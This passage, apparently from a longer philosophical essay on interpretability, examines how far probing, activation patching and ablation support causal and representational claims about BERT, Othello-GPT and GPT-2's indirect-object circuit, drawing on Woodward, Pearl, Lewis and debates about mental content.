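|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency type | 8.74 | 4.67 | 79.49 | 93.98 | 86.82 | 93.71 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 14.6 | 4.86 | 65.39 | 93.85 | 70.96 | 94.01 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 72.95 | 90.21 | 86.87 | 94.05 | 90.18 | 93.95 |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of the three cases, so those two results are not evidence that BERT uses grammar. With the other methods, random removal did almost nothing and targeted removal always did more. The original study's main conclusion, that BERT uses grammatical information in its last layer, therefore still holds, but the effects are much smaller. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered BERT's score by 32 points in the original study, but lowers it by only 7 with mean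 projection and 4 with LEACE. Most of the original drop probably came from removing other information.

In the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Joshi and colleagues write that removing the information used by part-of-speech probes had "minimal effect" on BERT's language modelling. The original tables contradict this for both versions of parts of speech, and BERT loses 23 points even when LEACE removes the 45-class version. "Minimal effect" would be accurate for phrase boundaries. Joshi and colleagues are right that a model may not use what a probe can extract, but parts of speech are a poor example.

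*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compares leading methods for removing or changing a property, and finds that all of them involve a tradeoff between how completely they do this and how well they leave everything else alone. Methods that change the property to a different value tend to be more reliable than those that delete it. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that more powerful methods, which can also remove information that linear probes miss, may do more "collateral damage". The original researchers also advised care with causal interpretations, and described what they removed as only an approximation of the property.

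### Woodward's interventionism

Woodward's interventionism explains why the dispute over methods of removal matters. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), Woodward holds that X causes Y if, in some circumstances, an intervention on X would change Y or its probability, whether or not anyone could carry it out. An explanation of Y must then help answer what Woodward calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions, by showing how Y would have differed if the factors it cites had been different.

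Such an explanation relies on a generalisation that still holds when someone intervenes. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to the weight hanging from it, and this remains true as someone adds weights, until the spring deforms. Despite that limit, the rule can explain why a spring is ten centimetres longer than it was this morning. A generalisation needs to hold under only some interventions to explain anything, but it explains more if it holds under more of them. The regularity between barometer needles and storms does not meet even this minimum, because moving the needle does not change the weather.

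A finding about BERT can be explanatory in this sense even if it holds only for English sentences and one layer, but it must rest on an intervention that meets Woodward's condition that an intervention on X affect Y only through X. Removing 738 directions to remove dependency types violates this condition because it also removes much of the information about word identity in BERT's representations. Philosophers call such interventions "fat-handed".

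The random removals are meant to measure how much of the effect comes from the extra keys. They work well if they do little harm themselves, as with mean projection and LEACE. If they bring BERT down to 5% accuracy, a targeted removal can hardly do worse, so the comparison shows little. Like the forecaster with her storm, researchers can see that LEACE is the better test without settling what causation is.

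### Pearl's three rungs

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, often drawn as the rungs of a ladder. Joshi and colleagues apply these levels to interpretability, using a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests as an example. Let x be a prompt, h the activations in some layer and y the output, where y = 1 if the model refuses.

The lowest rung is association. If p(y | h) ≠ p(y), the activations h help predict whether the model will refuse, y. A researcher may then say that refusal is decodable from the layer, meaning that a probe can predict it from the activations, but not that the layer computes refusal.

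At the middle rung, intervention, the researcher sets the activations to new values h′ and compares p(y | do(h = h′)) with the usual rate of refusal. If the two differ, she can conclude that changing these activations changes refusal under the conditions she tested. This doesn't yet show that the result will hold for new kinds of prompts, or that she has found the mechanism of refusal, since other parts of the model might have the same effect.

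The top rung is the counterfactual. Suppose the model complied with a harmful prompt x₀. The researcher asks whether it would have refused x₀ if the activations had been h′. The answer applies to this one run and may not extend to other prompts.

Evidence from one rung does not generally settle questions on the next. The barometer shows this for association and intervention, and the gap between the upper two rungs is easier to see in medicine. Suppose that in a large trial, half of the patients who take a drug recover, and so do half of those who don't. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure every patient who would otherwise have stayed ill and keep ill every patient who would otherwise have recovered. The trial's results would be the same either way. But a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it in the first case and stayed ill in the second.

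Probes belong on the lowest rung and amnesic probing on the middle one. The fall from 94.12% to 90.18% with LEACE is an average over many words, so it does not show whether removing part-of-speech information would have changed BERT's choice of any particular word.

### A study of fifty papers

Joshi and colleagues suspected that researchers often describe evidence from one rung in language that belongs to a higher one. They extracted 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026, mostly about circuits, stored facts, steering and similar topics. For each claim, they recorded the rung of the method and the rung of the wording. They counted "correlates with" and "is decodable from" as association, "causally affects" and "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "represents" and "the circuit" as counterfactual. The gap is how many rungs the wording is above the method.

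One claim rested on conceptual analysis and had no method to rate. The other 185 claims included 86 (46.5%) with no gap, 76 (41.1%) with a gap of one rung and 23 (12.4%) with a gap of two. So 99 claims (53.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 63%) used wording that could suggest more than the method supports. Typically, a one-rung gap occurred when researchers patched activations and then wrote about "the circuit", and a two-rung gap when they trained a probe and then wrote that the model "encodes" something. The rate was about the same in abstracts (53.3%) as in the rest of the papers (52.9%), so a shortage of space doesn't explain the wording.

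The main annotator was a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, under human oversight. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then rated the same claims separately. Their agreement was 0.66 for the rung of the method and 0.56 for the rung of the wording, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The second figure fell below the 0.6 threshold that the researchers had set in advance. The share of claims rated as having a gap ranged from 34.4% for one model to 65.6% for another. When Opus 4.5 repeated the task with a fixed prompt, the share it found fell from 53.5% to 41.9%.

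Agreement on confidence was much worse, at 0.11. Opus 4.5's average rating of its own confidence, on a five-point scale, fell from 4.94 for claims with no gap to 4.04 for claims with a gap of two. The models hardly agreed about which claims were hard, so this drop may only reflect how one model rates itself, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. It may not mean that larger gaps are harder to judge.

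The results also depend on how one reads a few verbs. "The circuit" may just mean the circuit that the researchers found. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting 12 claims whose gap came only from conventional phrases of this kind, the share fell to 47.0%. The paper is itself inconsistent about "encodes". The instructions for annotators put it on the top rung, but the checklist that the paper offers to other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of association. The two also disagree about interchange interventions, a form of activation patching, which are on the middle rung in the instructions and on the top rung in the checklist. If "encodes" only means "carries information about", a researcher who says it after training a probe has not exaggerated. (Whether "represents" should mean more than this is the problem raised by the Othello network.)

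Joshi and colleagues say the study measures how readers might misunderstand claims, and that nobody should cite it as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. That description is fair, and the study is good evidence that the field uses causal language loosely, but weaker evidence for any particular percentage.

### Could the same run have gone differently?

Joshi and colleagues claim that counterfactuals about particular prompts are "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". If so, most explanations of single outputs would be hard to verify, because someone who asks why BERT chose "the" in a certain sentence is asking about that sentence. The claim is much less convincing for networks than for patients. It is convincing for patients because a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment.

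Their own example is a language model that continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ask what the model would have output if its fifth layer had had the activations it has for "The Colosseum is in". Following Pearl's three-step method, they infer from the actual run any hidden factors that influenced it, change the activations, and work out the new output with the hidden factors held fixed. They say that activation patching carries out only the second step, because the other two require a structural model, which in Pearl's framework is a list of equations for the system.

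But the program that runs the network is such a model. If the network always takes the most probable word, its output depends only on the prompt and the weights, and the researcher has both. The first step is then trivial because no hidden factors remain. She runs the prompt again, replaces the activations in the fifth layer and lets the program compute the rest. If the output is "Rome", the network would have produced "Rome" with those activations. To check that nothing else has changed, she can run the prompt again without the replacement and confirm that the output is "Paris".

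Language models often choose words partly at random, which makes the problem harder but still soluble. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, point out that two systems can agree on the results of every intervention and still disagree about counterfactuals. A small example of this uses the following probabilities:

| | Paris | Rome | Madrid |
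|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| After the change | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Suppose the program lays the three words end to end on a line from 0 to 1, with Paris first and each word as long as its probability. It then draws a random number and picks the word at that point. If the number is 0.3, the program picks Paris before the change, whatever the order of the other two words. After the change, Paris covers only the stretch from 0 to 0.2, so the program picks Rome or Madrid, whichever comes next on the line. Both orders give the same probabilities, so recording only how often each word appears could never show which order the program uses.

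A researcher who has the program can look up the order and record the random number. Ravfogel and colleagues use a different procedure, which adds random noise to each word's score and picks the highest total:

word = argmax (score + noise).

Once the noise is fixed, the output is determined. If nobody recorded the noise, their method infers which values could have produced the observed text and samples from those. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the same idea to rewrite student essays. It stores the noise, changes the prompt to ask for an essay with a different score, and replays the noise so the new essay stays close to the old one.

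For claims about activations, the upper two rungs are close together, because a researcher with access to the program can run the intervention on the exact input that interests her as often as she likes. She may lack that access when she studies a commercial model through a website, and some hardware adds numbers in a varying order, which can slightly change the results. She can often remove these practical obstacles.

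Joshi and colleagues have a better case when the claim is about a concept. Suppose a researcher asks whether BERT would still have chosen "the" if it had not had information about parts of speech. Nothing in the program is labelled "parts of speech", so she has to decide which change to the activations would amount to BERT's lacking that information. INLP, mean projection and LEACE are three different choices, and they may give different answers for the same word, just as they give different averages. By rerunning the network, she can find out exactly what happens under each change, but not which change her question was about.

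Even a change aimed at one concept often affects others. Ravfogel and colleagues changed two larger language models in several common ways, including steering and editing stored facts, and then replayed the noise. Changes related to gender also altered completions unrelated to gender. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state assumptions under which the data would single out one way of locating a concept, and they are right that patching alone does not supply these assumptions. They also doubt that there need be one true set of concepts to find, which bears on the networks that compute exclusive-or. The difficulty of singling out one way to locate a concept affects averages over a million runs as well as single runs, though their abstract suggests it is about single runs. It comes from the word "concept" and would also arise on the middle rung.

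A successful probe can be the first step toward claiming that BERT's last layer carries information about phrase ends, or that BERT chooses words partly because of information about parts of speech. Only the second claim implies that BERT would predict words less well, especially words like "the" and "and", if someone erased the information. If erasing the information and nothing else left the predictions as good as before, the second claim would be false, but the first would still be true because it is only about a correlation.

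## Othello: explaining a move by what the model represents

The experiments on BERT erased information and measured how much worse its predictions became. With a board game, researchers can instead replace information and use the rules to work out how the predictions should change. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this for Othello and concluded that their model represents the board. If they are right, it seems natural to say that the model predicted a move to the square A4 because it represents A4 as empty. This explanation refers not only to activations and their effects but also to what the activations are about, which philosophers call their content.

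In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. The game starts with four discs in the centre. A player must place each new disc on an empty square so that it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal can therefore depend on discs that were placed many moves earlier and have changed colour several times since.

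### From lists of moves to a board

Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only to predict the next token in 20 million games of random legal moves. Each of its 60 tokens stood for one square outside the centre. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. After training, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second model, trained on a much smaller set of championship games, chose illegal moves 5.17% of the time.

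The first model had not simply memorised its games. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. This copy still chose illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, only slightly better than the 27% or so they got wrong on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer got as few as 1.7% wrong on the trained network and about 25% wrong on the untrained one. This difference suggests that most of the information came from training the network, not from the probe.

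To find out whether the model uses the information, the researchers changed the activations until the probe read one square differently. Let x be the activations, p(x) the probe's reading, and B′ a board that differs from the actual one in a single square. They repeatedly applied the update

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x,

where L measures how far the reading is from B′ and α sets the size of each step. They did this in five layers, starting with the fourth, because an edit to one layer leaves unedited information elsewhere for later layers to pick up.

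If N moves are legal on B′, a perfect edit makes those moves the model's N highest-scoring ones. Li and colleagues counted both the illegal moves in the top N and the legal moves missing from it, so each wrong move counts as two errors. Without an edit, the model averaged 2.68 errors, or 1.34 wrong moves, per position. With an edit, it averaged 0.12 errors, or about one wrong move in every 17 positions. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game could reach, where a table of which moves tend to follow which would be little help.

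Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes did not need the extra layer. They trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is. These probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, whereas linear probes for black and white never got much above 75%. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one description into the other, but a linear probe cannot easily do so because "black" means "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next.

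Nanda and colleagues also used simpler edits. They added a multiple of the probe's direction d to the activations, x′ = x + αd, to shift the model's representation of a square towards "mine", "yours" or "empty".

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues: unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
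| Nanda and colleagues: edits after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |

Nanda and colleagues also erased discs by pushing their squares towards "empty", and report that this worked as well as the older method.

They also traced how the model computes "empty". In the first layer, attention heads, which copy information from one position in a sequence to another, copy each move to the later positions. Their output for a move to A4 points almost directly away from the direction for "A4 is empty", with an average cosine similarity of −0.862 (−1 would be exactly opposite). A probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before these heads and 98.9% after them.

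### Many local rules

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) think the model probably computes the board with many rules, each covering a small area, rather than with one compact procedure. For example, one neuron in an early layer roughly follows this rule: if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule goes wrong when B4 or C4 already belongs to the other player, but later layers usually correct the mistake.

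Other neurons detect the lines of discs that make a particular move legal. There are 1,036 such patterns. For about three quarters of them, Lin and colleagues found a neuron in the fifth to seventh of the model's eight layers that almost perfectly detects a group of patterns including that one. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Singh, Wen and colleagues ablated the neurons for one pattern at a time. On the 48 squares farthest from the centre, the probability of the move fell by an average of 0.062 when that pattern made it legal and 0.031 when a different pattern did. It fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first set of cases and 0.76% of the second. The neurons help the model predict moves that their patterns make legal, but the model has other ways to predict the same moves.

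A model can use many local rules and still represent the board, since some of the rules compute the board and others use it. A commenter on Lin and colleagues' post pointed out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also looks like a long series of local checks when it runs. The findings are evidence against the model using a single compact procedure, but the edits had never tested whether it did.

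Two other findings limit what the board can explain. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the correct moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board, so the model may have a shortcut for crowded positions. Editing the represented board still changed the model's predictions in these positions, as the last row of the table shows. The championship model is a harder case. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) report in *From States to Dynamics* that Vafa and colleagues found that a model of this kind may predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. Its predictions must then depend on something besides the board. The model trained on random games did not show this inconsistency.

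### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for saying that activations represent a property: they carry information about it, the system uses this information for its task, and the activations could misrepresent the property.

The information condition requires only a successful probe, so it is correlational. Othello-GPT easily meets it for empty squares.

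The use condition is interventional. Harding imagines an edit a that makes the activations h less informative about the property while leaving everything else alone. For every plausible probe g for the property, the edit must satisfy

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)),

where H measures the probe's uncertainty. If a probe is sure that A4 is empty, H is 0; if it considers "mine", "yours" and "empty" equally likely, H is about 1.58 bits. Probes for other properties should give nearly the same readings as before. If the output then gets worse in the way one would expect, the system was using the information.

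The Othello edits differ slightly because they replace one definite reading with another. This makes them a more demanding test in one respect, since they have to produce particular new moves, not merely worse ones. They also seem to leave the other squares mostly unchanged, because the predictions would not have fitted the edited board so well if many squares had been disturbed. Li and colleagues tried penalising changes to other squares, but this brought no clear improvement.

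Testing the explanation of the move to A4 would mean changing the model's representation of that square from "empty" to "mine" or "yours". If the model represents A4 as empty and uses that representation to predict moves, it should stop predicting A4 after the edit. The average results come from edits that change a disc's colour or erase it, so they support this expectation but don't test it directly. A researcher who wants to explain one particular move can run the edit on the game in which it occurs.

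The third condition is included because a representation can be false, and information alone does not allow for error. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that, on the philosopher Fred Dretske's notion of information, a state can carry the information that A4 is empty only if A4 really is empty. The edits show that Othello-GPT's activations can be false, since after an edit they fit a board that differs from the real one and the later layers still process them in the usual way.

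Harding requires another intervention to establish that a particular error comes from misrepresentation. The researcher corrects the activations, again without changing other properties, and checks whether the output improves.

### Is the content a fact or a gloss?

Realists about content think there is a fact about what an activation represents, regardless of why anyone asks. Harding's example is the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory that an internal state represents a property if it carries information about the property and this helps explain how the system performs a task it has learned. Othello-GPT learned to predict legal moves, and activations that correlate with A4 being empty help it do so. On Shea's theory, these activations therefore represent A4 as empty, and this fact is part of the reason the model succeeds.

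In *Deflating Mental Representation*, Frances Egan defends a deflationary account. She agrees that internal states are real and cause behaviour, but thinks that people attribute content to them for practical purposes. In a summary of the book on the Brains Blog, she denies that calling a state a representation presupposes any special relation between the state and what it is about. On her view, the same state could have had a different content or none. *Decoding cognitive neuroscience* argues against her that content is sometimes part of a scientific theory, but it also illustrates her view with a brain area associated with faces. Activity in this area varies with many things, and a scientist may choose "face" as the content because that best suits what she wants to communicate.

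In Othello-GPT, we can similarly choose between describing a square as "empty" and as "not yet played". Discs never leave the board, so outside the centre a square is empty exactly when nobody has played there. "Not yet played" is closer to how the first layer computes the reading, while "empty" is closer to what makes a move legal. We cannot distinguish the two by probing the model on legal games, and editing the activations changes both readings at once. A deflationist can use whichever description suits the explanation, but a realist must find a reason to prefer one or accept that the content is indeterminate, which Harding thinks may be right in some cases.

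The choice of squares is also open to question. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) notes that a convention maps each token to a square. Suppose somebody rotated the board 180 degrees and relabelled the tokens to match, so that the token for A4 stood for H5. The starting position would look the same, so every legal game would still be legal. The network's numbers would also be the same, but people would say that it represents H5, rather than A4, as empty. A realist can reply that the history of the training data makes A4 the correct square. But a network with the same weights, trained on games recorded with the rotated labels, would return the same tokens.

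The later layers respond to the activations, whatever these are about, which is a problem for the idea that content itself helps produce the output. Harding agrees that the state carrying the content is what interacts with the rest of the system. A realist who thinks that the content has its own influence needs an argument beyond the edits, because an edit can change the content only by changing the activations.

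A more modest realist would say that content explains why the moves are legal. The activations and weights explain why the model returned a certain token, but whether the move is legal depends on how that token relates to a board. The explanation should include that relation, but a deflationist can include it too, by making two claims that would be true even if nobody used the word "represents": the activations correlate with the board, and the later layers respond to them in a way that fits the rules.

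If content is only a gloss, the explanation of a single move keeps its causal claims and its connection to the board, but not the claim that "empty" is the uniquely correct description. Losing that claim would matter to someone who wanted to know whether Othello-GPT has thoughts about squares, but it doesn't change what happens when a researcher edits the model's representation of A4.

*Deflating deflationism about mental representation* objects that deflated representations undercut the main reason for positing representations at all. But even in a deflated sense, the word "represents" is useful for Othello-GPT. The directions for "A4 is empty" may consist of different numbers in two separately trained models, and readers can see from the label "empty" what the directions have in common. The label also lets people who know Othello predict the results of edits nobody has tried. Saying that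 the model represents the board therefore adds something to a list of past interventions, but only a correlation with the board and a prediction about further interventions.

Another objection is that Egan's realism about states and her pragmatism about content may be, as Mace and Roskies put it in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, "uneasy bedfellows". Othello-GPT might seem to illustrate the problem, because researchers found the "empty" direction by training a probe on boards with the empty squares labelled, so they needed the content to find the state. But the direction they found is a list of 512 numbers, and anyone can add it to the activations without knowing what it is supposed to mean.

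### Explaining an illegal move

The model's errors seem to favour the realist. Suppose a disc is already on A4, but the probe classifies the square as empty and the model predicts A4 as the next move. The obvious explanation is that the model wrongly represents A4 as empty. If content is only a gloss, it is less clear what the model got wrong.

A realist would say that the activations misrepresent the board, and that this explains the failure just as true representations explain success. A deflationist would say that the activations took values they usually have when A4 is empty, and the later layers responded as usual. The computation followed the weights exactly, and the move counts as an error because the researchers are interested in legal Othello.

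Both predict that correcting the reading of A4 will remove the illegal move. If it doesn't, both should look for the cause elsewhere, such as in a faulty rule for turning the board into moves. Cao and colleagues found that probes can distinguish three kinds of illegal move: moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap no discs, and moves that would have been legal for the other player. The last kind might come from confusing "mine" with "yours", in which case correcting whether A4 is empty would not help. Cao and colleagues leave causal tests to future work.

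The early rule about A4, B4 and C4 makes the realist's account harder to apply. When B4 already belongs to the player whose turn it is, the neuron pushes it towards "theirs". One could say that the neuron misrepresents B4, or that it correctly represents that someone has just played A4 and that B4 and C4 are occupied, which is an unreliable guide to who owns them. A realist can argue for misrepresentation because later layers use the signal as information about ownership. This is a good reason, but it has to be established by intervention that later layers use the signal this way.

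*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects Harding's third condition on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. That does not seem like enough reason to ignore errors. If the model made the illegal move because it misrepresented A4, correcting that representation should repair the move, whereas a failure elsewhere in the model would call for a different edit.

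A false probe reading does not by itself explain an error. Cao and colleagues found that the average probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. The original study's error rate of 0.01% counted only the model's top choices. Nanda and colleagues found that probes also become less accurate late in the game. The two trends may be connected, but both could occur because crowded boards are harder to work out.

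Even the best of Li and colleagues' probes misread 9.4% of the championship model's squares, or about six on a full board. Some of these mistakes may be the probe's rather than the model's. Someone looking for a misread square to blame for an illegal move would usually find one, even if it had nothing to do with the move. Correcting the squares one at a time would show which of them, if any, affected the move.

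## Indirect objects in GPT-2: causes with backups

Changing one part of a network may have little effect on the output because other parts compensate. This often happens in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Researchers found three components that supply a name the model needs to complete a sentence. When they removed all three, the model still chose the name, almost as confidently as before. If a cause is something without which the output would have been different, these components hardly count as causes, even though they had supplied the name.

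### How GPT-2 finds the name

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) completes such sentences. They filled 15 templates with random names, places and objects. To score the model, they subtracted the logit of the subject (John) from the logit of the indirect object (Mary). The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The indirect object had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

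One way to do the task is to list the names in the sentence, cross out any that occur twice and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small does roughly this, using 26 of its 144 attention heads, which they sort into seven groups.

| Group | What the heads do |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", find the first one and signal its position |
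| Induction | Send the same signal, using what the previous token heads recorded |
| S-inhibition | Pass the signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Copy the name they attend to, usually "Mary", into the output |
| Negative name mover | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Copy the name into the output if the name movers are missing |

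The researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's activation only along chosen routes through the network. They took the replacement values from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. Replacing the activation of any of three heads, called the name movers, along the direct route to the output greatly lowered the logit difference. The researchers then applied the same method to the routes leading into the name movers, found the S-inhibition heads, and continued back towards the input.

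If GPT-2 excludes names that occur twice, repeating the correct name, "Mary", should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence was about John, this happened only 0.4% of the time.

They also set three tests for the circuit as a whole. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when the heads in C work normally and every other head outputs its average activation over sentences with unrelated names. Let M be the whole model.

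- Faithfulness requires F(C) to be close to F(M). The two differed by 0.46, so the circuit alone kept 87% of the logit difference.
- Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay close when both lose the same heads K, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every K. It was small for random choices of K and for whole groups, but a search for the worst K found differences of up to 3.09.
- Minimality requires every head to matter in some setting. For each head, the researchers found other heads whose removal left it with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference.

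The completeness result means that the model uses something outside the 26 heads. Testing faithfulness cannot reveal this. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the whole model's score, closer than the 26-head circuit did, even though the smaller circuit was easier to show to be incomplete.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backups when they removed all three name movers to check that they had not missed any copies. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Using path patching on the damaged model, they found that other heads now had large direct effects on the output, and they labelled the top eight backups. Before the removal, only four of the eight closely resembled name movers. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, and the last two mostly copied the subject.

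They guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model that DeepMind had trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, although it may have contributed to it in GPT-2.

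McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a component's importance. The total effect is how much the output changes when a researcher alters the component and lets everything after it respond. The direct effect is how much the output changes when the component is altered but everything else keeps its original value. They removed each layer in turn on 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport an athlete played. In many layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect because later layers compensated for the loss. This compensation was strongest in the middle of the network, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

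Part of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before. The rest came from late layers that normally lower the leading token's score, but lowered it less once that token had lost support. These two changes can have the same effect on the output, so we cannot distinguish them by measuring the output alone.

### How stable the circuit is

Wang and colleagues studied one trained model and one family of sentences. Later work shows that the results depend on both. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that differed from one another only in the random numbers used in training. All six solved the task at least 98.9% of the time. For each model, the researchers tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of sentences. They replaced each subset's activations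 on one sentence with those from the other and checked whether the model then gave the other sentence's answer. Switching the answer reliably required at least three heads in GPT-2 small, but two were enough in each of the other models. Under a stricter standard of reliability, some of those five also needed three.

The circuit found also depends on the wording of the sentence. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for circuits on variants of the same task, for example with two people or three, or with active or passive verbs. They then tested each circuit on the other variant. For GPT-2 small and indirect objects, they compared seven pairs of variants. In six pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant, and in the seventh neither did. Across four tasks and three models, both circuits worked on the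 other variant in only 43 of 136 pairs.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, also find that different templates activate different circuits for indirect objects and other tasks. An example from another model, Pythia, suggests why. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) compares a sentence in which people "were working at the store" with one in which they "were commuting to the station". The second sentence contains "to" twice, and Pythia uses an extra step to identify which "to" introduces the recipient.

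Smaller changes to the prompts have less effect. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) replaces the places and objects in the prompts with new ones, such as "harbor" and "coin", and reports that the circuit is robust to this change. The logit difference fell only from 3.73 to 3.47.

Some of the instability comes from the search methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) shows that automatic methods find different circuits when researchers draw a new sample of data, more so in larger models. Wu and colleagues reduced this variation with a better way of scoring connections, but the differences between templates remained. Averaging over templates can also hide these differences. Rai and colleagues used a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box, and found a single circuit that was faithful to both tasks, even though the circuit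 for each separate task failed on the other.

The 2022 circuit is therefore best read as an account of how one trained model handles sentences of one general shape. It can still explain why GPT-2 small answered "Mary" to the sentence about the store, but a researcher who wants to explain the model's answer to a differently worded sentence has to check the circuit again. The backups may change too, since *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that compensation for one of the name movers grew with further training.

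### A head that did the work

A toy example shows the problem that backups create. Suppose the score for "Mary" is the sum of what two heads add, each either 0 or 3, and the score for "John" is 0. Head A adds 3. Head B adds 0 when A is working and 3 when A is missing.

In the normal run, the score is 3 + 0 = 3. When a researcher removes A, the score is 0 + 3 = 3. The total effect of A is therefore zero, even though the whole score in the normal run came from A. If she removes A and also holds B at its original value of 0, the score falls to 0, so the direct effect of A is 3.

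The philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1973 that an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have occurred with C but not without it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers take this counterfactual theory for granted and overlook its known difficulties. In the toy example, the right answer doesn't depend on A in Lewis's sense, because the model would have given it without A.

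Lewis also counted C as a cause of E when a chain of such dependences connects them, even if E does not itself depend on C in this way. The toy example contains such a chain if we treat the signal from A as it arrives at the output as a separate event. The signal depends on A, and the answer depends on the signal because changing it on arrival is too late to affect B. (Path patching makes the same change when it alters only the direct route from a head to the output.) A is therefore a cause on Lewis's fuller theory.

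But chains of dependence can also connect events that don't seem to be cause and effect. In an example Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but it is strange to say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive, since the hiker would have survived if the boulder had never moved. Counterfactual dependence is therefore not transitive.

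The toy model behaves in the same way when the researcher removes A. Whether B adds 3 depends on the removal, and once A is gone, the right answer depends on B. By the chain rule, the researcher caused the model to answer correctly by damaging it.

Mueller expects transitivity to fail often in networks, because many routes connect most pairs of components. This affects which components researchers find. In a circuit for continuing numbered lists in a small Pythia model, earlier researchers had found a feature for "next item" that had no inputs, because their search kept only components that affected the output. Mueller searched instead for components that affected this feature, and found features for particular numbers, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences. Mueller therefore recommends reading each arrow in a circuit as a claim about only the two components it joins,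 unless every path between more distant components passes through a single bottleneck.

### Two causes or one cause and a spare

Mueller's other difficulty is overdetermination, in which an effect has several causes that are each sufficient for it. In another of Hall's examples, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have shattered it, so the bottle's breaking doesn't depend on either throw. Chains don't help, because the bottle would still have shattered if something had stopped one of the rocks in the air.

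An unused backup is different. Suppose Billy holds his rock ready but throws only if Suzy doesn't. Suzy throws, and the bottle shatters. Suzy alone broke the bottle, even though it would have broken without her. Philosophers call this preemption, and Mueller classes GPT-2's backup heads as an example.

Ablation can easily miss the difference. Suppose an overdetermined model has two heads that both output 3, and its score is the larger of the two.

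| Intervention | Score with a backup | Score when overdetermined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Remove A | 3 | 3 |
| Remove B | 3 | 3 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 |
| Remove A and hold B at its original value | 0 | 3 |

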